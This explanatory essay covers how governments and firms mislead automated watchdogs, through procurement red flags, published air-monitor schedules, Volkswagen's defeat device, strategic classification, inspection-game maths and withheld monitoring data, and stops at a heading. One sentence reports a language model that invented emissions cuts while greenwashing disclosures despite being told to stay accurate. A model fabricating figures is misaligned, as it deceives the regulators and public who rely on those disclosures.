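# How Powerful Actors Can Manipulate the AI Systems That Monitor Them

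## What an automated watchdog reads and who controls it

An automated watchdog is a system that uses software, often machine learning, to flag possible misconduct by a person or organisation. Audit offices, environmental agencies, journalists and researchers run such systems, mainly because there is more material than people can read. Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, has about 1,157 audit staff for roughly 13,000 purchasing processes a month, according to Borges, Belga and colleagues in *ALICE*. The monitored party is the government, company, official or armed force under scrutiny. It often produces, stores or publishes the records that the software analyses, which lets it mislead the watchdog without touching the software.

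### Three kinds of watchdog

Procurement risk scoring searches public purchasing for signs of corruption. It looks for red flags, which are measurable features of a transaction or record that analysts take as signs of possible wrongdoing, such as a tender (an invitation to bid for a public contract) that drew a single bid. Salazar (2024), in *Red flags in public procurement*, describes 73 of them and stresses that they signal risk but don't prove wrongdoing. The CGU's tool, ALICE, checks about 500 tenders a day. It searches the documents for wording that could shut out competitors, looks suppliers up in government databases of punished or ineligible firms, and compares prices with those of past government purchases.

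Other watchdogs work from physical measurements. The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) searches data from more than 30 satellite instruments for methane plumes from oil and gas sites. Its models found 80–85% of the confirmed plumes before an expert looked, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), and analysts verify every detection before notifying a government or company.

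The newest automated watchdogs use language models to read filings or news. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tracks what 1,362 UK companies disclose about AI in their annual reports. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) applied a similar method to US securities filings and found that the share of AI-related passages describing actual use of the technology fell from about one in four to about one in seven. Both are research projects that can't punish anyone, but a regulator could use the same technique to look for exaggerated claims.

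### From event to consequence

A bribery case from Jiangshan, a small city in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, shows the whole path of a piece of evidence. *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (吕, 2026) recounts that 26 companies bid to install decorative lighting in the city. The winner's credentials and technical qualifications were unremarkable, but the evaluation experts scored it well above average on them. Years later, the city's anti-corruption office ran the old data through a new monitoring system, which warned of unfair experts and bid rigging. Investigators followed the lead and found that the winning company's owner had gone through a local official, Feng Jiang, to seek a favour from the person in charge of the tender, and had paid 500,000 yuan. Feng was sentenced to two and a half years in November 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026).

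The evidence passes through eight steps: event, record, transmission, collection, model, alert, human review and consequence. A powerful monitored party may influence any of them.

The software had no record of the bribe, only a set of scores, so much depends on who makes the record. In *The payment heterogeneity index*, Christodoulides (2026) searched 38,966 payments by the City of York Council for unusual patterns, using data from the council's own transparency release. A factory that houses its own smokestack sensor can tamper with it. A satellite passing over a gas company's pipeline is out of the company's reach, which makes it an independent source, meaning one that the monitored party cannot alter by the same act that alters the others. Cryptography does little for a reading that was false from the start. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* points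 out that encrypting corrupted data only locks in the errors, and recommends several input channels that can check one another.

The law determines what a monitored party must hand over to the watchdog, and a government can write such rules for itself. Under a 2016 statute, Brazilian state companies may keep the estimated value of a contract secret. Dantas and Martins (2022) found in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice* that ALICE therefore mostly fails to collect that figure for these companies. The secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since bidders who know the estimate may bid up to it, but it also removes a number that would help expose an inflated price.

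Automated watchdogs collect documents from archives that often belong to the monitored party. ALICE, for example, gathers some of its documents from the purchasing portal of Petrobras, the state oil company. *A Cascaded Unsupervised–Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (Torres, Riofrío and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kapak, a research project in Ecuador, uses crawlers to continuously copy official procurement data, partly to guard against irregular changes to the originals. Copying protects against later edits but doesn't help if a record was already false when the crawler copied it.

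ALICE derives its reference prices from past government purchases, so a public body that has overpaid for years helps set the price range that counts as normal.

Alerts can reveal a watchdog's rules to the people it monitors. At the end of 2024, 26.1% of ALICE's 891 users worked in bodies that the CGU audits, and the CGU plans to show alerts to officials while they are still drafting a tender. In the Dominican Republic, the procurement agency's system emails the purchasing body an explanation of each flag and advice on what to do next. These alerts help honest officials fix mistakes early, but dishonest officials can use them to find out which wording passes. Dantas and Martins left the individual tests out of their study because the CGU keeps them secret and publishing them could help people get around them.

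Reviewers depend on whoever sets their budget. The CGU is part of the same federal executive that it audits. Borges and colleagues describe senior management's backing as critical to ALICE, which the CGU shelved for a time in 2016 because of technical and organisational limits. They report no improper motive, but a government that wanted to disable such a tool could quietly do so in the same way. A similar problem arises in the private sector when a factory pays the firm that operates its emission monitors.

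The last step is for someone to act on the alerts. ALICE sent 1,276 alerts in 2020, from which the CGU opened 77 preventive audits, and officials suspended or cancelled tenders worth R$718 million. Suspended or cancelled tenders totalled more than R$9.7 billion over 2019–2022, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation. MARS has far less leverage. Only about 12% of its notifications received a response in 2025, according to *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide for governments by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The guide proposes that a government official notify the operator, the operator identify the source and report back, and the official verify the answer. The operator thus supplies part of the finding about itself, although later satellite passes can show whether the leak stopped. The IEA also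 advises governments to give these officials clear legal authority to demand a reply.

### What manipulation is for

Most manipulation aims to hide misconduct. The monitored party wants its own cases to look ordinary, and it succeeds if no alert appears.

A powerful actor may also want a watchdog to flag a rival. The Ecuadorian classifier, for example, looks for accusations of corruption in the comments that bidders post before a contract is awarded. Three annotators labelled the training comments by whether they alleged or strongly implied irregular conduct, regardless of whether the allegation was true. A company that expected to lose could therefore raise the suspicion score of a competitor's tender by posting a false accusation.

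A third aim is to exhaust the reviewers. Dantas and Martins examined 17 ALICE alerts about three state technology companies and counted 13 as false. Each alert generally took one auditor up to seven working days. Nobody had planted the false alerts, but they still took time that the auditors needed for other work. Someone who triggered false alerts on purpose, for instance with a decoy campaign, could waste more of that time.

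Finally, a monitored party may try to discredit true evidence. It can plant a false item, wait for the watchdog's operators to publish it, then expose the mistake and use it to dismiss everything else they have published. Sometimes it doesn't need to plant anything, because it can use the system's real errors in the same way.

Manipulation differs from ordinary error because someone intends it to change the result. Christodoulides notes that split or clustered payments may be an attempt to dodge controls, but can equally come from fixed fees and regular billing schedules, and so uses the score only to rank suppliers for human review. Auditors can measure ordinary error by having people check a sample. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, such a check changed the estimated share of passages about actual use by nearly five percentage points. The same check would have missed a well-made lie in the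 filing itself, because the human auditor reads the same sentence as the model and reaches the same conclusion. Manipulation is also concentrated in the guilty cases, which are few, so a random sample may contain none of them.

Fraudsters without institutional power are a closer comparison. Miller's *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection* describes criminal networks that send government benefit systems many variants of a claim and observe which ones get paid. Denial letters help them because the law requires agencies to give reasons. Robles's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports a US appeals board's finding about a single firm. Such people can be quick and inventive, but they can influence the system only through what they submit. A ministry, by contrast, may write the disclosure rule, keep the archive, receive the alert and set the reviewer's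 budget.

### Counting true and false alerts

Four quantities describe how well a watchdog performs. Recall is the share of real cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are real cases. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases.

Suppose a watchdog checks 1,000 items a day and 10 of them are real cases, a base rate of 1%. With a recall of 90% it flags 9 of the 10. With a false positive rate of 1% it also flags 9.9 of the 990 innocent items, on average. Of 18.9 alerts a day, 9 are true, so the precision is about 48%. In general:

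precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

About half of the alarms from this seemingly excellent watchdog are thus false. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, does not reveal this problem. The watchdog scores 98.9%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. Small changes in the inputs make a large difference, as the table shows.

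| 1,000 items a day | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real cases, recall 90%, false positive rate 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Only 1 real case | 0.9 | 10.0 | 8% |
| False positive rate of 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Recall of 30% | 3 | 9.9 | 23% |

Hiding misconduct lowers recall, while framing and exhaustion add false alerts. An attempt to discredit the evidence may leave all the performance figures unchanged and influence only the people who read the results.

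In the Ecuadorian study, annotators found 143 accusatory comments among 5,005, a base rate of just under 3%, and the classifier reached a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.91. If the test data had the same mix, this implies a false positive rate of about half a percent. If accusations were ten times rarer, only about a third of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. Torres and colleagues report that earlier attempts with large language models had high recall but very low precision.

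A monitoring tool can be worth using even when most of its alerts are wrong. ALICE was right in 4 of the 17 alerts that Dantas and Martins checked, or 24%, and the CGU was still examining one of those four. The sample was small and not random. Yet changes to three of the tenders led to recorded savings of R$18.4 million, which the study equates to about 60 years of one auditor's salary.

Some of these quantities are hard to measure outside a laboratory. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) had no verified collection of emission-free places to test against, so the researchers ran their detector on 20,000 satellite scenes where NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expected few plumes. They judged 355 detections to be probably genuine and treated the other 1,158 as an upper limit on false alarms. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection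 of CH4 point sources* (2025) reports that combining several models for MARS cut false detections by over 74%. Recall is harder to measure because no one has a list of the leaks that everyone missed. The 80–85% for MARS is a share of confirmed plumes, so it excludes an unknown number that both the software and the analysts missed.

### Why past accuracy may not last

Developers usually test a detector on old cases, from a time when the monitored party did not know about the detector or had no reason to care about it. Once the detector is in use, the data may change in response. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that it can happen without deliberate manipulation. In a mild example from China, Wang Conghu, a procurement scholar at Renmin University, told 凤凰网 that some purchasing bodies hesitate even to hold normal meetings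 with companies since AI began to re-examine old tenders. A detector trained on the earlier pattern of contacts would now face a different one.

Strategic classification is the theory of how parties deliberately change what a detector measures to get a favourable classification. A party can change its measured features from *x* to *x′* at a cost *c(x, x′)*, and it chooses the change that gives it the greatest benefit after subtracting that cost. If an alert would cost a company 100 and rewording a document costs 5, the company rewords the document. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses a number *L* to measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the classifier. *L* is larger where manipulation costs less. At *L* = 0.7, a practitioner needs about 11 times as much data for the same level of reliability. At *L* = 1 or above, the parties can shift their features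 at least as fast as the classifier changes. Institutional power lowers the cost of manipulation, because a party that already keeps the record can change it with little effort.

Firms changed how they write once machines commonly read their filings, according to research by Cao and colleagues cited in *Reading Is Not Using* (2026). Language models make such rewriting easier. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), a model told to greenwash corporate climate disclosures invented emissions cuts even when instructed to stay accurate, and sometimes buried useful information under buzzwords. A careful auditor could catch the invented figures, but the padding contains little that anyone could prove false.

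The operators may not notice that their detector has started missing most misconduct. If recall in the 1,000-item example drops from 90% to 30%, daily alerts fall from 18.9 to 12.9, which looks much like a decline in misconduct. A real figure from the Dominican Republic is similarly ambiguous. The share of tenders with a single bid fell from 63% in 2020 to 60% in 2023, during reforms that included automated red flags. Salazar also reports more than 20,000 newly registered suppliers, which suggests real competition, but token second bidders would also have lowered the share.

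Checking old records partly avoids this problem. The experts who scored the Jiangshan bids did so before the program existed, so they could not adapt their marks to it. Shanghai has since run a similar check on 12,000 past construction projects. In Hefei, a model that had screened more than 200,000 bid documents by June 2026 helped the police with 324 cases of collusion, though the published figures leave out false alerts. 吕 expects bidders to change how they evade detection once they know which patterns the models recognise. Guilty parties cannot change what they did on projects already in the archive, but they could still tamper with the archived records.

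## Behaving well only when measured

A monitored party can mislead a watchdog without altering any record. If it knows when, where or by what indicator the watchdog measures it, it can behave well on whatever is measured and do as it likes otherwise. Every reading is accurate, but the watchdog will be misled if it assumes that the days, streets or tenders it didn't measure resemble the ones it did. An audit that looks for tampered instruments or monitors switched off on bad days will miss this, because neither has happened.

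### The six-day calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses air monitors to judge whether counties meet national limits on particulate matter, the tiny airborne particles in soot and dust. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Most monitors collect particles on filters that staff must fetch and analyse in a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites sample only once every six days, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The agency publishes the next year's sampling dates on its website.

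A site on this schedule has no readings for the other five days. Nobody could tell from the official record, however good their software, whether those days were dirtier. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, filled the gap with data from a NASA satellite that estimates the amount of particles in the air from how much sunlight they scatter and absorb. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 every morning, whatever the EPA's calendar. Zou matched its data for 2001–2013 to 1,193 sites in 563 counties and estimated, in simplified form:

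log(particles at a site on a given day) = β × (1 if the day is unmonitored, otherwise 0) + controls + error

β is the difference in particle levels between unmonitored and monitored days. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so β should be close to zero unless people are responding to the monitoring schedule. Zou found that the air held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Adding controls for weather, season and day of the week left the estimate unchanged.

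Several checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation. The gap did not appear around sites that sample every day, or around more than 800 monitors of hazardous air pollutants that mostly follow the same six-day calendar but have no legal limit attached to their readings. Zou also tracked 490 monitoring sites that the authorities closed. The gap there was about 2.1% while the monitors were running and vanished afterwards, because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests people had been holding pollution down on those days rather than just moving it to other days.

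The gap varied widely with recent air quality. It rose above 7% when a county's particulate level in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and was almost zero when recent air had been clean. A 7% gap means that the recorded average is about 6% lower than the true one, which could be enough to bring a county slightly over the limit back under it. This conversion is rough because the satellite measures the whole column of air over a 10-kilometre square, while the monitor measures one point on the ground.

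It is less clear who was responsible. Factories don't usually see last month's readings, but local governments do, and they suffer the penalties. They also issue public air-quality warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that governments were about 10% more likely to start one on a monitored day. This amounts to only about 100 warnings, but it is direct evidence of official behaviour. The evidence about factories is more circumstantial. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which run at about 60% of capacity and so can postpone work. Power plants often run around the clock, so postponing work would be expensive for them.

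More frequent sampling seems to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, Zou found a response at some of these sites far from any daily monitor.

### Clean air around the monitors

When measurement is continuous, people can't time their good behavior to match it, but they can still behave well only near the monitors. China's central government automated its air monitoring stations in three waves between 2012 and 2014, partly because some cities had been manipulating their data. The new stations reported in real time and gave local officials almost no opportunity to alter the figures. At the same time, the government set air-quality targets for cities and judged each city by the average reading across its stations.

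*Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to compare changes in pollution near monitoring stations and farther away. The two kinds of area had followed similar trends before automation. Afterwards, pollution near the automated monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away. A summary of the research, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the cleaner zone extended 3 kilometres from a monitor. It also reports only a small fall in pollution for cities as a whole, which could have been due to chance.

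City governments were open about this. The researchers found 121 official documents from 72 cities that mentioned measures specifically near monitors, such as coal limits, traffic restrictions and dust suppression. Satellite readings of heat suggest that the probability of industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a monitor fell by 10.1% relative to unmonitored areas. The air near the monitors also became more humid, as it would if workers were spraying water to keep dust down.

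Cities with a history of manipulating data had larger gaps after automation, apparently because officials there switched to another method when the first became too difficult. The gap was also larger where city leaders had better prospects of promotion. Some of the clean-up was real and benefited people who lived near the monitors, but they tended to live in richer and more urban areas. The readings had also become a worse guide to the air everyone else breathed.

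River monitoring in China has a different weakness. Automated stations measure the concentration of pollutants, and a reading above a set limit triggers an inspection. But more water dilutes the pollutants, so if heavy rain triples the river's flow, three times as much waste can pass the station at the same concentration.

Zhao and Yuan (2026), in *Pollution in the Rain*, examined daily readings from 147 stations in 2014–2019. After more than 15 millimetres of rain in a day, pollution fell at stations with little industry upstream, as dilution would predict, but rose at stations with many polluting firms upstream. The researchers tested whether rain washing fertiliser and household waste into rivers could account for the rise, and concluded that it could not. Firms did not increase production on rainy days. Those with large tanks appear to have stored untreated wastewater in dry weather and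 released it when it rained. Zhao and Yuan estimate these rainy-day emissions at roughly 75,000 tons a year of chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution. That equals 43% of the reduction in industrial emissions the government had planned for 2016–2020.

The stations in this case ran continuously and nobody falsified their output. They measured a mixture from many sources, and a firm could keep the mixture under the limit without keeping its own waste under control. Zhao and Yuan therefore recommend sensors at the end of each factory's discharge pipe, where rain makes no difference. Such sensors are somewhat less independent, because they stand on or near the property of the company they monitor.

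### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Volkswagen automated the same kind of behaviour. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show in a laboratory test that the car meets emissions limits. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a speed profile that regulators publish in advance. The standard American city test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles.

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. They concluded that they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and still build a car that enough people would buy. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they instead wrote software that recognised the published speed profiles used in emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back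 on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States.

The legal term for such a mechanism is "defeat device". In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed 926 versions of the software for one type of engine computer and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, spanning eight years. The collection was not a random sample of cars, so the proportion is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. They also found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X that relied on official tests being short.

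The exposure of Volkswagen began with road tests that did not examine the cars' software. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary traffic. The researchers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, in cities and up and down hills in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15–35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5–20 times. When the state regulator tested the same two cars in its laboratory, they passed with about half the permitted emissions or less.

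The third car made the result more convincing because it stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so real traffic alone did not explain the Volkswagens' emissions. It exceeded the limit only on the hilly route, by a factor of about ten. The choice of routes mattered too. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, but it met the limit on some flat stretches of highway under cruise control, so a short road test there might have cleared it.

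The road tests showed a discrepancy but not its cause. For over 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations that blamed the discrepancy on innocent technical problems. Meanwhile, engineers improved the software, adding a check of the steering wheel's angle in 2014 to help it recognise when a car was on test rollers. The company told regulators and customers that the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation. Volkswagen later agreed to pay criminal and civil penalties of $4.3 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion, and to test its cars with the same kind of portable equipment that had exposed it.

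### Red flags that officials know about

In procurement, the measure may be a choice an official makes on a form. An official who wants to favour a company can declare a purchase urgent to avoid open competition. Urgency is therefore one of the best-known red flags, but an official who knows this can choose another method.

Decarolis and Giorgiantonio (2022), in *Corruption red flags in public procurement*, tested red flags on Italian roadwork contracts from 2009–2015. They had basic data on 12,786 contracts from ANAC, Italy's anti-corruption authority. For 3,553 contracts, about 60% of which were also in the first set, they obtained the full tender documents from a private company. This let them study indicators that ANAC does not systematically collect, such as restrictions on when bidders can visit the worksite. They took some of these indicators from court cases. In one case near Naples,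 an official used compulsory site visits to learn who planned to bid and passed the names to a Camorra clan, which could then dissuade the bidders.

To test red flags, Decarolis and Giorgiantonio needed a way to identify suspect contracts, so they used police records. They counted a contract as high-risk if the police had ever investigated an owner or top manager of the winning firm for corruption, abuse of power, rigging auctions or similar crimes. About 15% of contracts were high-risk by this definition. They then used several statistical methods to see which features of a tender predicted that its contract would be high-risk.

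The best predictor of risk was a scoring system that combines price with other criteria such as technical quality. Such systems have honest uses, but they leave more room for judgement than comparing prices alone. In the smaller dataset, the association with risk was stronger when more of the points depended on qualitative criteria. Urgency was associated with slightly lower risk. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio argue that corrupt officials avoid the most obvious red flags because they know ANAC is watching them.

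This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test it directly, and the statistical evidence is weak. The negative association for urgency was not statistically significant. Only about 2% of the contracts in the larger dataset, roughly 250, used the urgent procedure, so a few dozen high-risk ones determine the result. Even the result for the scoring system was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

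There are other possible explanations. Some urgent contracts respond to real emergencies, such as a damaged road that may need repair whoever wins the job. Corrupt officials also may not have needed to claim urgency, because Italian law let officials use negotiated procedures for many smaller contracts anyway. Officials did so at their own discretion in 41% of the contracts with full documents. The police records also leave uncertainty because they concern a firm's managers, not the particular contract. A manager whom the police once investigated may have won this contract honestly, and a careful briber may never have been investigated.

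Two red flags that ANAC can see also fit the theory poorly. The scoring system remained the best predictor even though ANAC collects data on it. Giving bidders less time than the law requires was also a significant sign of risk in the smaller dataset. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio suggest that corrupt officials may keep using the scoring system despite the extra scrutiny because it is an unusually effective way to steer a contract. On this view, a red flag remains useful even when everyone knows about it, if corrupt officials would lose a lot by avoiding it.

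The evidence for using indicators that officials don't expect is also mixed. Adding them barely changed the results of the linear models, which had about 25% precision in the smaller dataset, only moderately better than the 15% an auditor would get by picking contracts at random. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, improved its recall from 81% to 91% and reached 100% precision. But those results mostly reflect how closely a random forest can fit data it has already processed, so they don't show that it would find corruption in future tenders.

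A better test would track how well a red flag predicts corruption over time. If officials are evading the flag, it should predict corruption until they learn that auditors use it, and then stop predicting it. If the flag never predicted corruption, evasion is probably not why it fails.

### How much inspection is enough

Economists use a simple model, the inspection game, to work out when a party gains from breaking a rule. Suppose a violation brings a gain *b* if nobody detects it. The watchdog inspects with probability *p*, and an inspection detects an existing violation with probability *d*. The chance of getting caught is therefore *pd*. A party that gets caught loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. The expected payoff from a violation is:

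(1 − pd) × b − pd × F

The party has no reason to violate the rule if this is zero or less. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

pd ≥ b / (b + F)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the chance of getting caught must be at least 1/5, or 0.2, to deter a violation. If an inspection detects 80% of violations, the watchdog needs to inspect a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If an inspection detects only 20%, the watchdog must inspect every time, and below that, no amount of inspection is enough at this penalty.

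Manipulation like Volkswagen's lowers *d*, the chance that a test detects cheating. Regulators required every model to pass the laboratory test, so *p*, the chance of being tested, was as high as it could be, but the test had almost no chance of catching a car whose software recognised it. More tests of the same type would have achieved almost nothing. A larger fine would also have done little, because the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The road tests worked because they raised *d*.

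The inspection schedule affects *p*, the chance of getting caught. Suppose the watchdog can run one inspection every six days, and each inspection detects 80% of that day's violations. If it picks the day at random and keeps it secret, a violator has about a 13% chance (1/6 × 0.8) of getting caught on any day. If it publishes the date, the chance is 80% on that day and zero on the other five. The table shows the results for two penalties when the gain from a violation is 1.

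| Penalty | Chance of getting caught needed to deter | Secret random schedule (13% every day) | Published schedule (80% on one day, 0% on five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | Deters every day | Deters only on the inspection day |
| 4 | 20% | Deters on no day | Deters only on the inspection day |

With the larger penalty, the random schedule works far better than the published one and requires no more inspections. No penalty can make the published schedule deter misconduct on the five days without inspections. As the second row shows, though, when penalties are low and inspections rare, a random schedule makes the expected penalty on any given day too small to deter anyone. A watchdog this weak would do better to announce its inspection days and at least secure good behaviour on those.

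The EPA's main particulate limits apply to averages over several years, so a county doesn't face a separate penalty each day. But officials who know the monitoring dates can still cut pollution on just those days, one in six, and lower the recorded average by the full size of the cut. If the dates were random and secret, the same effort would on average lower the record by only a sixth as much, and officials would have to cut pollution every day to get the full benefit.

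China's central government periodically sends teams to audit local governments for about a month. These inspections deter firms from polluting water, but only temporarily. Zhao and Yuan found that the extra pollution on rainy days fell sharply when a team arrived, then returned to its old level within a month of the inspection's end.

### Why a stricter threshold can backfire

A watchdog that knows about gaming may want to tighten its rule, and the theory of strategic classification explains the drawbacks of doing so. *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three co-authors, presents a model in which the designer of the classifier moves first and the other party already knows the rule when it acts. The designer therefore needs to choose a rule that will work after everyone has responded to it.

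A hypothetical watchdog scores 1,000 public bodies on the quality of their purchasing records and flags those that score below 60. The 900 honest bodies are spread evenly over scores from 60 to 89 and the 100 corrupt ones from 40 to 59, so the threshold separates them perfectly. If a corrupt body can raise its score through cosmetic changes, such as better paperwork, at a cost of 1 per point, and avoiding a flag is worth 15, any corrupt body with a score of 45 or more will raise it to 60. The example assumes that honest bodies don't touch up their records.

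| Threshold | Corrupt bodies flagged (of 100) | Honest bodies flagged (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, before anyone games it | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| 70 | 75 | 300 | 20% |
| 75 | 100 | 450 | 18% |

At a threshold of 75, even the best-scoring corrupt body would have to pay 16 to avoid a flag that would cost it 15, so all 100 corrupt bodies give up and the watchdog catches them. But the watchdog also flags half of the honest bodies. They could avoid this by making the same cosmetic changes, but then the rule would force honest people to spend money on appearances. Small organisations, which may have nobody to do this work, would be the most likely to be investigated.

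Making the score harder to fake works better than raising the threshold. If each point were three times as hard to fake, a corrupt body could gain only five points. With the original threshold of 60, the watchdog would then catch 75 of the 100 corrupt bodies and flag no honest ones. A threshold of 70 caught the same number but also flagged 300 honest bodies. A designer can make faking harder by measuring something that a party can change only by behaving better, or by checking the same conduct through an independent source.

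The example assumes that corrupt bodies are no better at gaming the score than others. But a powerful ministry may find it much easier than a small town council to raise its score. A threshold high enough to catch the ministry would then flag even more of the honest councils.

### Should detection rules be secret?

Secrecy seems an obvious defence if parties can only game a rule they know. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio recommend limiting access to information about which features of a tender the authorities monitor and how they use the data. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA took a similar approach to its new emissions tests. "They don't need to know," EPA official Grundler said of the carmakers, according to Good Morning America. Secrecy also makes manipulation more expensive. A company that doesn't know which test is coming has to prepare for many, and at some point it may be cheaper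 to comply.

Secret monitoring schedules and rules can be hard to keep from the people being monitored. Zou considers a random schedule for air monitoring but points out two problems. Filter sampling needs staff and laboratory work, which are difficult to arrange at short notice. The EPA could set random dates at the start of the year, but local governments might pass them on to local polluters. Secret red flags can also leak through court cases, news reports and academic papers. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio recommend keeping red flags secret but acknowledge that their own article can help reveal them. They describe an endless game of cat and mouse, though they doubt that the article will change much in the short run. A patient adversary can also work out a hidden rule by trial and error, as benefit fraudsters do.

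The first argument for publishing the rules is fairness, because people should be able to find out what the law requires of them before someone punishes them for breaking it. An honest official who knows that a very short bidding period looks suspicious can extend it, which improves competition even if the red flag becomes less useful. Secrecy can also protect the monitoring system from scrutiny. If a government runs the system, outsiders need to know its rules to check whether it flags opposition-run cities more readily than others, or whether someone has removed the test that would have caught a minister's friend.

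Outsiders can also repeat a public test. Contag and colleagues note that regulators standardised and published the emissions test so that independent parties could carry it out transparently and fairly. Publishing the test let Volkswagen recognise it, but also helped to expose the company. Because the limit was public, Thompson and colleagues could say that the cars exceeded it by a factor of up to 35. Their comparison with the laboratory results was meaningful because the laboratory procedure was public too.

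These arguments mostly concern different parts of a rule. Fairness requires a published standard, such as the amount of nitrogen oxides a car may emit, but not advance notice of the day, route or temperature of a check. Outsiders can still review the checks afterwards if the watchdog records what it did and releases the record once it can no longer help cheats. Red flags are harder to divide this way because the suspicious feature is often legal and there is no clear standard to publish. The watchdog can then explain the general kinds of risk it looks for and withhold the exact thresholds and weights, provided that an independent auditor can inspect them.

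The EPA chose such a mixture in September 2015. It told manufacturers in a letter that, in addition to the standard cycles, it might test any vehicle under any driving conditions reasonably expected in normal use (EPA, 2015). Carmakers knew the limit and the range of possible tests, but not which test they would face. The EPA warned that the extra tests might lengthen certification.

Varying test conditions slightly can help investigators detect defeat devices. In a guide to catching them, ICCT (2019) describes testing two vehicles on the road and in the laboratory under changing conditions. Their emissions rose sharply in routine city driving and after small changes in air temperature. Emission control also seemed to change with the length of the test and how the testers had prepared the car. A sudden jump in emissions just outside the official test conditions does not prove intent, since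 engineers sometimes reduce emission controls to protect an engine, but investigators can use it to identify which part of the software the manufacturer should have to explain.

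## Withholding data

The counties in Zou's research had cleaner air on days when a monitor was running. A monitored party that operates the monitor itself has an easier option, because it can leave the bad days unrecorded. The recorded values are again all true, but the data has strategic missingness, meaning gaps that occur because the missing values would have been damaging.

### How ignoring a gap rewards it

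The usual way to handle missing days is to leave them out and average the rest. As Zou pointed out in an interview with Resources, this amounts to filling each missing day with the average of the recorded ones. It does little harm if the gaps are random. If bad days are more likely to be missing, the average comes out too low. Let *m* be the share of days missing, *R* the average of the recorded days and *M* what the missing days would have averaged:

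true average = (1 − m) × R + m × M

The published figure, *R*, is too low by *m* × (*M* − *R*), so a few gaps can make a large difference if they fall on the worst days.

Suppose the limit for a pollutant is 12 micrograms per cubic metre. A site records 80 of the 90 days in a quarter, and the readings average 11. The 10 missing days would have averaged 30. The site reports 11 and passes, but the true average is (80 × 11 + 10 × 30) / 90, or 13.1.

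A machine-learning model has the same weakness if its developers drop incomplete records or fill the blanks with an average. The model then treats missing data as ordinary behaviour, so a party with something to hide does better to withhold data than report it truthfully.

American air-quality rules give state and local governments an incentive to withhold data. These governments run the monitors that determine whether their own areas meet federal limits. The EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its required samples in a quarter, and it ignores the missing days when it calculates the averages. The site in the example missed only 11%. If a monitor misses more than 25%, the county becomes "unclassifiable", which in practice has the same consequences as meeting the limit.

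A local agency that wants to hide a violation of the fine-particle limit has to turn its monitors off on the most polluted days. Turning them off for most of the quarter isn't enough by itself, because the EPA can declare a violation from as few as 11 days of data. Local agencies often know in advance which days will be the most polluted, since many of them also produce the air-quality forecasts.

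### The monitor on the firehouse roof

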